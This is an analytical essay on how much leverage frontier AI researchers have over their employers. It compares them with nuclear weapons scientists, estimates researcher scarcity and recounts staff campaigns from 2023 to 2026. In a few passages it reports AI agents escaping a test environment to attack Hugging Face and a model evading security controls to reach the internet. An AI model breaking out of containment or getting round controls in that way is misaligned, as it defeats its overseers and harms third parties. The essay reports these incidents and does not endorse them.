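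Clinton still needed the support of the laboratory directors, because a comprehensive test ban would have little chance in the Senate if they said the weapons would become unreliable. The Pentagon wanted any treaty to permit small tests. In August 1995 JASON, a group of independent scientists with security clearances, concluded that small tests would add little to confidence in the existing weapons. That month Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, and said the directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the arsenal.

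Their support came with conditions. Clinton promised to fund stewardship and keep the laboratories strong, and by the late 1990s the programme cost about $4.5 billion a year. He also introduced an annual certification of the weapons' safety and reliability, based partly on the directors' advice. If his secretaries of defence and energy told him they could no longer certify an essential type of weapon, he would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty and resume testing.

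Critics accused the government of buying the laboratories' support. The directors could reply that they needed better tools for a harder job, and both may have been true. Either way, the directors had leverage, because the president needed a credible assurance that few other people could give, and he paid for it. He could have replaced a reluctant director, but a successor who promptly gave the opposite advice would have convinced few senators.

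The directors' leverage still had limits. They did not get their tests, partly because JASON gave Clinton a second opinion from people with access to the same secret files. They won money and equipment for a programme that the government wanted to continue anyway. Oppenheimer's committee had asked for something much harder in 1949, when it advised the government not to build a weapon. Anyone who held such views in the 1990s was also unlikely to become director of a weapons laboratory.

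Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, and the Senate took it up in October 1999. The directors of the three weapons laboratories testified that stewardship was going well but that they could not guarantee its success. Paul Robinson, who led Sandia, the engineering laboratory, was the most sceptical and warned that a country that gave up testing would have to live with uncertainty. The treaty's opponents used these doubts effectively. The directors then said in a joint statement that they were confident a fully funded programme could maintain the arsenal without tests.

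On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, 19 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Only four Republicans voted for it, so party loyalty probably mattered more than the directors' testimony. But the testimony gave senators who already disliked the treaty a respectable technical reason to oppose it. Despite the vote, the government kept to its moratorium and the laboratories kept their stewardship programme.

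## Labour-market data on how scarce frontier AI researchers are

Weapons designers roughly agreed on how many good designers the United States had, but counts of AI experts range from about a hundred to more than a million. The range is so wide mainly because the counts cover different jobs.

No dataset directly measures how quickly a company could replace researchers who left. Headcounts, author lists, pay and job moves provide some evidence, but they support different conclusions.

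### Counting researchers

The largest counts come from searching job records for keywords. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) uses about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. It classes anyone whose job title or description contains an AI-related term as "AI talent", which gives about 1.2 million people. This definition would probably include an analyst who uses machine learning to forecast a supermarket's sales, but such an analyst could not replace a researcher at a frontier company.

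The smallest figure is the guess of 100 people that Brookings published, and even its source was speaking loosely.

Company headcounts are more reliable, but they include sales staff and everyone else as well as researchers. The Information reported in 2023 that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 people that year and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic had about 940 by the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so it grew more than fivefold in the 21 months before its prospectus. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI has roughly 4,500 people and plans to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026.

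Comparisons of staff numbers between companies are rough. The research institute Epoch AI collects these numbers from company statements and news reports, and its *AI companies* warns that the count for Google DeepMind may leave out the kind of support staff that OpenAI's includes. Press figures may also be months old. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports that market research firms often give higher figures than the press, and that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has cautioned against the higher figures for OpenAI.

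Frontier AI companies do not publish how many of their employees do research, so the nearest substitute is their job advertisements. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI. If the same shares applied to existing staff, Anthropic would have about 640 researchers and OpenAI about 315.

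Those two numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Job advertisements show whom a company wants to add, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. A company with a full research team would advertise few research jobs however much it depended on that team. Many engineers outside the research category also do work essential to a training run.

Author lists are another way to estimate how many people it takes to build a model. Three people wrote the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the boom in neural networks. Eight wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and 14 wrote Meta's first paper on its Llama model in 2023. By 2025, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 named more than 3,000. Teams grew less than the author lists did, because Google now credits people for small contributions. Short lists,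 on the other hand, may omit the staff who kept the computers running. Anthropic usually publishes its model reports without individual authors, so this method misses one of the most important companies.

Talent trackers built on conference papers are better at showing where researchers come from than how many a company could hire. The think tank MacroPolo made the best-known tracker by sampling authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In its 2022 sample, about 42% of the top researchers worked in the United States and 28% in China. But frontier companies keep many of their methods secret, so some of their most valuable staff rarely publish or appear in such samples.

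### Tax-style records for 42,000 researchers

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracks researchers even after they stop publishing. It links people who have published academic papers to confidential US Census Bureau data on employers and quarterly earnings, which states collect for unemployment insurance. It matches people by name, location and employer, and counts them as AI researchers if they published most often in AI or a closely related field. This gives a sample of 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021.

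Researchers who moved from a university to industry went on to publish about 65% fewer papers a year than those who moved between universities. Tracking researchers through their papers therefore works less well once they join a company.

In 2015 dollars, the earnings of the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while those of the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. The gap between them grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million a year. Among scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by only 75%.

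This gap compares the best-paid people in each sector, and it is much larger than what a typical professor would gain by leaving. Researchers who moved to industry earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed universities. The average man doing AI research in industry earned about $158,000 a year in 2011–2021, and the average woman $113,000. Companies were bidding hard for a small group and paying the rest like other skilled professionals. The study counts about 18,000 industry researchers in that period, so the top 1% would be around 180 people.

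After 2017, the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left each year for large, established firms (at least 20 years old, with at least 1,000 employees) rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share leaving for other firms stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues connect the change to the transformer, which favoured companies with large amounts of data and computing power. But Google, a very large employer founded in 1998, reached the 20-year threshold in 2018, so its change of category may account for part of the increase.

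If researchers need equipment that only a few companies own, they have fewer places to take their skills, which weakens their bargaining position even when their pay is rising. The study's data end a year before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show how far this has gone. Its definition of established firms also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they are too young. The study leaves out people who never published and does not count unexercised employee options, so it probably understates top pay.

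### The hiring contest of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited for a new unit, Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself. The best-known offer, to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up, was reportedly worth $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*. Such offers usually consist largely of shares that recruits receive only if they stay, so the headline value may differ greatly from what they are eventually paid.

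Much of the public information about these offers came from Meta's competitors. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta was offering his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who was then leaving OpenAI for Meta with two colleagues, publicly denied that they had received them. Altman and Amodei both had reason to make their staff look hard to recruit. Altman also said that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted Meta's offers, and Amodei said that some Anthropic employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", as TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports.

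Ordinary specialists earn far less. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic was advertising jobs paying in the mid to upper $200,000s for experts who try to stop its models from helping people cause particular kinds of harm.

Anthropic's prospectus gives firmer numbers on shares, but only for the whole company. At the end of June 2026, its outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than employees and other holders would have to pay to exercise them. About $50.1 billion of that was in options they could already exercise. The remaining $48 billion, in options not yet exercisable, averages roughly $9 million per employee, though early staff hold much more than recent hires.

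The unvested options give the company leverage over its staff and suggest that it was willing to pay a lot to keep them. Vested shares reduce that leverage once staff can sell them, because the proceeds make it easier to live without a salary. In April 2026 Anthropic bought $4.66 billion of shares from current and former employees and other selected holders, so some of its researchers can probably afford to resign.

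### Why companies might pay so much for replaceable people

A company in a race may pay a great deal to get something slightly sooner. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. thezvi gives its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $180 million a day. If a new model raised revenue by 10%, releasing it a week earlier would bring in about $130 million extra. A researcher who made that possible would be worth millions even if someone else could have done the same work a week later.

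Expensive computing has a similar effect on pay. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, a researcher who got the same results with 1% less computing would save the company about $400 million a year. In 2025, computing made up $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses, more than pay and all other expenses combined, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

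High pay suggests that employers see differences between researchers, because competition among many equally good people would push pay down. But the economist Sherwin Rosen showed in 1981 that small differences in talent can produce huge differences in earnings when each person's work reaches a large market. A company might pay ten times as much for someone who is 5% better, even if it could do well with the next candidate.

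Companies may also pay to keep a person away from a rival, and secrecy raises salaries. In an essay, Schneier and Nathan Sanders cite evidence that research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than similar jobs that forbid it.

The essay argues that firms overpay for individuals because teams now do most important science. It cites studies in which papers by larger groups had more impact. If that is right, a single star researcher has less leverage than the salary suggests, but a team that left together could have more.

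### Who moves, and what happens when they leave

Data on job moves come mostly from online career profiles. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reconstructs careers from 2010 to 2022 and dates each move by the year the new job began. A company's place in the network of moves helped predict its later market value, even after allowing for how many AI workers it had. This fits the idea that people carry useful knowledge between firms, though successful firms may instead find it easier to recruit.

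The venture capital firm SignalFire published more recent figures in 2025. It found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* adds that all four companies were hiring engineers faster than they were losing them, with ratios ranging from 1.17 hires per departure at Google to 2.68 at Anthropic. Profiles can be out of date, however, and when TechRepublic reported that two engineers had left Anthropic for Meta, neither had updated his profile.

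Publicly reported moves by prominent researchers are much rarer. *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025*, by the little-known compiler Keenable, lists 33 moves among five leading companies between January 2025 and August 2026. It deliberately excludes unconfirmed moves, so the true number is certainly higher.

Steady movement between companies helps researchers by showing that they have other offers. But those who move also bring what they learned at their old employer. Over time this makes the companies' staff more alike, and so easier to replace.

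Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) recounts that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president of research, left with six colleagues over disagreements about safety and founded Anthropic with them in February 2021. Less than two years later, OpenAI released ChatGPT. The departures may have slowed OpenAI, but they did not stop it from leading the field. The people who left were clearly very capable, since they built a competing company, but they were valuable to OpenAI rather than indispensable.

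Meta is the best case on the other side. By August 2025, only three of the 14 people who wrote its first Llama paper still worked there, and TechRepublic was describing its models as underperforming. Losing those people may well have hurt, but the effect is hard to separate from that of Meta's other decisions, and some may have left because they could see the work going badly. Zuckerberg's spending does suggest that Meta thought it lacked the right people. A company with less money might have had to give up, but in September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* still included Meta among five of the world's top frontier developers.

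### How quickly others catch up

That group of five also includes SpaceXAI, which began as Elon Musk's company xAI only in 2023. Musk spent heavily on computers. His success shows that a very rich newcomer could assemble a competent team in a few years, though he did it partly by recruiting experienced people from other AI companies.

The Chinese company DeepSeek is better evidence of how far the skills have spread. In January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched a type of reasoning model that OpenAI had first shown four months earlier without publishing the method. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Most of these researchers could not have learned their skills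 by working at an American frontier company.

Other developers have kept up a similar pace. Yeni Şafak reports that Epoch AI finds open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by only about four months. The gap varies by task, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

The short gap between the leading employers and their competitors suggests that ideas leak, that capable outsiders rediscover them, or both. If a few hundred people held knowledge that nobody else could work out, their employers should stay ahead for years. The skills needed for nuclear weapons spread similarly, but more slowly.

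A rival can also catch up by copying a leading model itself. It puts many questions to the model and trains its own on the answers. Mint reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, probably including other AI developers copying its models this way. Copying depends on someone else having built the better model first, so the four-month gap may overstate how many teams could have built such a model first. The gap also covers only released models, and companies may have stronger ones in-house.

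Even so, copying weakens the original researchers, because a finished model codifies some of their skill.

### An estimate of the pool and the quorum

These numbers allow a rough estimate of the researchers' joint share using the earlier formula, k/(n + 1), where n is the size of the pool and k is the quorum. The project here is one company training a competitive frontier model.

| Case | Pool (n) | Quorum (k) | Joint share | Refusals that would stop the project |
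|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18,000: everyone the Census-linked study counts as an industry AI researcher in 2011–2021 | 14: the authors of the first Llama paper | 0.08% | 17,987 |
| Middle | 2,500: five frontier developers with 500 researchers each | 85: Anthropic's entire staff at the start of 2023 | 3.4% | 2,416 |
| High | 636: Anthropic's own researchers, if they are 12% of 5,300 staff | 375: OpenAI's entire staff in February 2023 | 59% | 262 |

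The low case assumes that anyone who publishes on AI could soon do frontier work, which overstates how easily an employer could replace its researchers. Fourteen people would also struggle to train a competitive model today.

The middle case uses 500, a round number near the estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI, and assumes the other three developers are similar. It also assumes a company could hire from all its rivals. Anthropic had 85 employees a few weeks before it released its first Claude model. Some of them did no research, so 85 is too high for that time, but it is probably too low now because current models are far more complicated.

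The high case assumes that the company cannot hire anyone before its deadline. It bases its quorum on OpenAI's headcount the month before GPT-4 came out, and counts all 375 people as necessary, although some worked on other things.

All three cases assume that researchers are interchangeable. If a few dozen people have judgement that the others lack, they have more leverage than the table indicates and everyone else has less. The formula also leaves out competing job offers. AI systems that take over part of the research would lower k in every row.

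The middle case seems closest to the truth for a dispute that lasts a year or more, because the number of companies limits the researchers' share. Five developers train frontier models at the same time with separate staff. If each needs about the same number of people, the pool must be at least five times the quorum, so the share cannot exceed 20%. This holds even for the guess of 100 people in the world, since five equal teams could then have at most 20 members each.

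Researchers can get past that limit only while their company has no time to recruit from other companies. A walkout shortly before an important training run might create such a period, and stopping the work would take about two in five of the company's researchers. Judging by how quickly competitors catch up, the researchers would probably have months rather than years to use that advantage.

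## The record of AI researchers' campaigns

The staff of a frontier AI company have only once threatened to leave in numbers large enough to stop its work, and they won within days. Later campaigns relied on letters, public statements and individual resignations, and their results are harder to judge.

### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned in protest. Three days later more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate both men and then resign. The letter warned that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director who had voted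 to remove Altman, also signed. By 22 November Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

The OpenAI staff's threat to move to Microsoft was credible because they would have lost little by carrying it out. Microsoft ran the computers OpenAI used and had a licence to its technology, so they could have continued much the same work there. OpenAI would have kept almost nobody who could train a model. These conditions were close to those Shapley assumed, in which threats barely harm the people who make them.

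OpenAI's staff might not have won other demands the same way. Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, which the crisis put at risk. Their demand also concerned who ran the company rather than what it built or when it released products. If anything, the staff weakened the checks on its executives by defeating the board, which alone had the legal power to overrule them.

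### The right-to-warn letter of 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. They argued that companies had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight, and that with so little regulation only insiders could hold the companies to account (Stars and Stripes, 2024). They asked the companies to lift non-disclosure agreements and let staff raise concerns anonymously. They did not threaten to withhold work, and most had already left their companies.

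The signatories named dangers of AI, including misinformation and systems that cause deaths on a large scale, although CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a commentary from a Northwestern University research centre, complained that they wrote about legal paperwork instead of dangers. Companies could also grant a request about paperwork without changing what they built.

OpenAI had made its main concession before the letter appeared. In May 2024, after press reports about its exit agreements, it told former employees that it would not enforce clauses barring them from criticising the company. In September 2025 California passed a law that protects employees of frontier developers who report serious risks. The letter may have helped to bring the idea of such protection to legislators' attention, but they were also hearing it from others.

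### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack about a week before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July.

The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, although Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reported it as a plea to slow AI down. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues that the wording was deliberately narrow, so people could sign if they thought a slowdown might one day be necessary, whatever they believed about the present danger.

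The 1,134 people who had signed at launch included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. thezvi reproduces a tally from that evening that compares each company's signatures with the number of LinkedIn profiles naming it.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatures | LinkedIn profiles (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

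The LinkedIn figures probably overstate some workforces. If OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, as the Financial Times reported, nearly 8% of them signed. Anthropic had 546 signatories, about twice the 262 refusals that would stop its work under the high estimate given earlier. But not all of these signatories were researchers, and none promised to refuse anything.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Gold reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. Endorsing the letter required little of the companies, because it asked only that the government prepare for a possible slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so at that company it was hardly a case of staff pressuring management.

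The letter probably did more to show employees how many colleagues agreed with them. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder by then at the company Thinking Machines, wrote that it helped "establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. People are more likely to join a collective refusal if they expect others to join too, so the letter could matter later, even though nobody was threatening a refusal in July.

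### Coxon's resignation and the September essay

In late August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, published its findings on how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The report alarmed Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. On 8 September he resigned publicly, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives".

Coxon's resignation mattered because other researchers used it as an occasion to speak. His absence alone can hardly have slowed the work of a company of several thousand. One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to a New York Times report republished in The Irish Times. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements. Six people told The New York Times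 that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for slower improvement in AI models. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Amodei also committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

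Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's resignation, but the resignation may not have prompted it. Amodei had already signed the July letter, and he may have been working on the 3,800-word essay for some time. Altman told staff that week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, a much easier promise to make than slowing down alone.

The commitment on evaluators is easier to check. By late October Anthropic had agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, but not to some categories of information, including the internal designs of its models. OpenAI had run a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

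### Political money and state bills

Some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised a pro-AI political group that Brockman funded. At the end of September he dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages and attributes his decision to staff pressure.

OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that employees said they had helped move the company away from resisting such laws. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but said the company's positions depended on how quickly its technology was advancing.

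Anthropic's lobbying is a counterexample, because the company had the highest share of signatories in July. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic was privately circulating in the autumn. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and each order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws after public criticism.

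Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that by 30 November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Wiblin had urged staff to object, and some may have, but the criticism that is easiest to document came from outside the company. The episode suggests that staff can do little about lobbying they do not know about.

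### Washington's response

The government did not adopt the July letter's request as policy. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it was voluntary and covered internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. None of these is a tool for pacing AI development across companies, and the accord was not legally enforceable. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so they gave up little by accepting an auditor.

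Trump also rejected a slowdown. The Associated Press reported that he vowed never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the United States would not put on the brakes.

The researchers' warnings drew attention from both parties in Congress. Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations, and Representative Ro Khanna described Coxon's resignation and its aftermath as a wake-up call. But Congress had passed no law by early December.

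The researchers had less authority as experts in Washington than their technical reputations would suggest. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, called distrust the critical barrier, including distrust of safety advocates from inside the industry. The changes at OpenAI added to this distrust. Sources told Curi that policymakers were frustrated with companies that opposed regulation at some times and supported it at others.

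Researchers had a more promising way to influence state governments, because legislators often want to know whether the affected companies will fight a bill. Staff can influence legislators indirectly by persuading their employer to support the bill. They still depend on politicians who already want to pass it, much as Sakharov depended on Khrushchev having his own reasons to sign the test ban.

### The October dismissals

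On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni was campaigning to preserve the written reasoning that many AI models produce before they answer, which lets people check what a model is doing. Wang had coined the term "pacing", according to the letter the three later published.

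The fullest account comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source and suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR with its investigation.

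Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal. A week later, managers called them to separate meetings at the same time and fired them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters.

OpenAI says it found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement that Financial Express reproduces, it describes "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed, and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR they had broken its policies more than once. OpenAI has not published details of the violations.

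The researchers say they never shared company secrets and that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders. According to The Indian Express (2026), Korbak wrote that managers objected to how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it. Wang says managers cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it. OpenAI later told The Wall Street Journal that it did not object to the access itself.

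Both accounts may be partly true. OpenAI had good reason to look for a leak about one of its most valuable secrets, and disappearing messages would have made it hard for the three to prove their innocence. But managers gave them different reasons and, according to the three, put none in writing. As in the clearance cases of the 1950s, outsiders cannot judge the charge because the accuser keeps the evidence secret. *Astral Codex Ten* later said that the accusation of leaking seemed to be false, a stronger conclusion than the published evidence supports.

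The dismissals brought the company bad publicity but did not set off another revolt like the one in 2023. On 8 October the three researchers sent OpenAI's safety committees a letter asking it to preserve the ability to monitor its models and to keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI agreed with these aims but did not take the researchers back. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns.

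### Did elite researchers set company policy?

Curi's article makes the strongest claim for the researchers, describing a small group of them "wielding extraordinary influence" at OpenAI and other companies. It concludes that some had become nearly as important as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of the debate. But it adds that executives had also adapted to a growing political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Because some regulation seemed inevitable, companies had reason to shape it rather than simply resist it, whatever their staff thought.

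| Campaign | Participants | Demand | Threat to withhold work | Employer's response | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revolt, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 staff | Reinstate Altman, replace the board | Explicit | Gave in within days | None sought |
| Right to warn, 2024 | 13 current and former staff | Freedom to raise concerns | None | OpenAI had already dropped some restrictions | California protected whistleblowers in 2025 |
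| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Over 1,100 staff, including executives | Tools for a possible slowdown | None | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Voluntary accord without such tools |
| Coxon and colleagues, 2026 | One resignation, then statements and private appeals | Slower development | One person left | Leaders endorsed a slower pace and outside evaluators | Calls for action in Congress, but no law |
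| OpenAI's politics, 2026 | Some researchers and other staff | Less resistance to regulation | None stated | Brockman dropped a donation; OpenAI backed two state bills | States considered the bills |
| The three dismissed researchers, 2026 | Three safety researchers | Monitoring and outside evaluation | None | Agreed with the aims, kept them out | None |

Brockman's decision to stop funding a group that staff had objected to is the best evidence for staff influence in 2026. No safety incident had forced him to stop. But the public backlash had also made such a donation more embarrassing, and the concession was easy to make because it did not delay a model or reduce OpenAI's revenue.

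Incidents explain OpenAI's training decisions better than researchers' campaigns do. In September, the company delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Its executives might have done the same without pressure from staff.

Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is harder to explain that way, because Amodei said no security incident had prompted it. He also announced an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones. Many of his staff were worried, but he had also been expressing worry publicly for months.

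The witnesses have interests too. Researchers may exaggerate their part in changing a company's mind, and a company spokesperson would rather say that the company responded to evidence than that it gave in to a revolt. One source close to the administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. The source had no obvious reason to flatter the researchers, but may have wanted to belittle the company.

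Researchers probably did influence their employers, mainly on matters that required little of the company or where executives already half agreed. They did not need to make explicit threats. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers, which suggests that companies anticipate resignations. The October dismissals are consistent with this, because the three worked on safety and monitoring, and OpenAI could train its next model without them. OpenAI might have been more patient with a researcher whose departure would delay that model.

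### The case for organising now

Some employees wanted to make this informal influence more dependable. In September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged employees who stayed in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

In November Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that AI researchers should organise before the automation of AI research makes them replaceable. He does not think they need an officially recognised union. American labour law already protects "concerted activity", in which two or more employees act together over working conditions, so a company may not fire them for it. Alexander argues that many safety demands qualify, including those about whistleblower protection, the staffing of safety teams and the automation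 of researchers' own jobs.

Alexander also thinks organised researchers could overcome competition between companies. For example, OpenAI might tell its researchers to build a model that did more of its reasoning out of sight, because Anthropic would otherwise build one first. Organised staff at OpenAI could then ask their counterparts at Anthropic to refuse the same work. If both groups agreed, neither company would need to fear falling behind. Alexander hopes such a deal could become an industry standard or a starting point for government action.

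Labour law may protect researchers less than this suggests. It does not cover supervisors, and many senior researchers direct other people's work. As Alexander acknowledges, staff who strike over safety issues unrelated to their working conditions lose their protection against dismissal. Even when a strike over conditions is lawful, the company can hire permanent replacements. His argument therefore depends mainly on how hard researchers are to replace.

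Antitrust law is a problem for the agreement between companies. The Irish Times reports that executives already fear a joint slowdown would look like illegal collusion. Unions have more freedom to coordinate, but courts can withdraw it when a union combines with employers to restrict competition. Alexander admits that his example may be borderline legal and that much would depend on whether the chief executives had quietly approved it. This is a problem for his proposal because he recommends the method partly to staff whose executives would like to slow down but cannot agree to do so themselves.

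A pact between OpenAI and Anthropic would also leave out other developers, including Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which Alexander says could build the model anyway. thezvi noted that SpaceXAI was conspicuously missing from the July letter. Within days of Amodei's essay, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported disagreement over a coordinated slowdown. If competitors are only months behind, a refusal at two companies might delay the model by no more than a few months.

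Staff at those two companies also disagree. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and finds that some insiders want to stop training new models, while others think researchers can solve the control problem. According to Lotz, some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. These groups could probably agree on protection for whistleblowers, but a strike to halt training would be much harder to organise. In the bargaining model, a bloc that only half the researchers join can leave its members worse off than if they had bargained alone.

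Technology workers also have little experience of organising. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) describes Silicon Valley's white-collar staff as largely detached from organised labour. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) notes that the industry has long presented itself as a meritocracy with generous pay and creative freedom. Workers' detachment from unions may be changing. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that 1,200 Google DeepMind employees in London are due to vote on a union.

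Shareholdings give researchers a personal reason not to strike. Anthropic employees hold an average of roughly $9 million each in unvested options, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee at least $900,000 on paper. OpenAI's staff could protect the value of their shares by rebelling in 2023, but a strike to slow development would put that value at risk.

Alexander's deadline adds a further difficulty, because a company that expects its researchers to strike has one more reason to automate their work, and organising openly would warn the company.

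## Private employment and state service compared

Unlike the weapons physicists, AI researchers who object to military uses of a model must first persuade a private company. Even if they succeed, the government may buy from another company.

Private employment and state service partly overlap. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore under contract, so most weapons designers were formally university employees. But the government controlled the sites, money and clearances, so the university could do little to protect anyone. The AI companies are private, but they sell to the armed forces and do some classified work.

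| Condition | US weapons scientist, around 1950 | Frontier AI researcher, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | The government owned the laboratories and all fissionable material | Companies own or rent the chips and data centres |
| Dismissal | The contractor could dismiss; the Atomic Energy Commission could withdraw clearance | The company can dismiss; the state can exclude people only from classified work |
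| Other employers | None for weapons design, since one government paid for it all | Several rivals, though some contracts delay a move |
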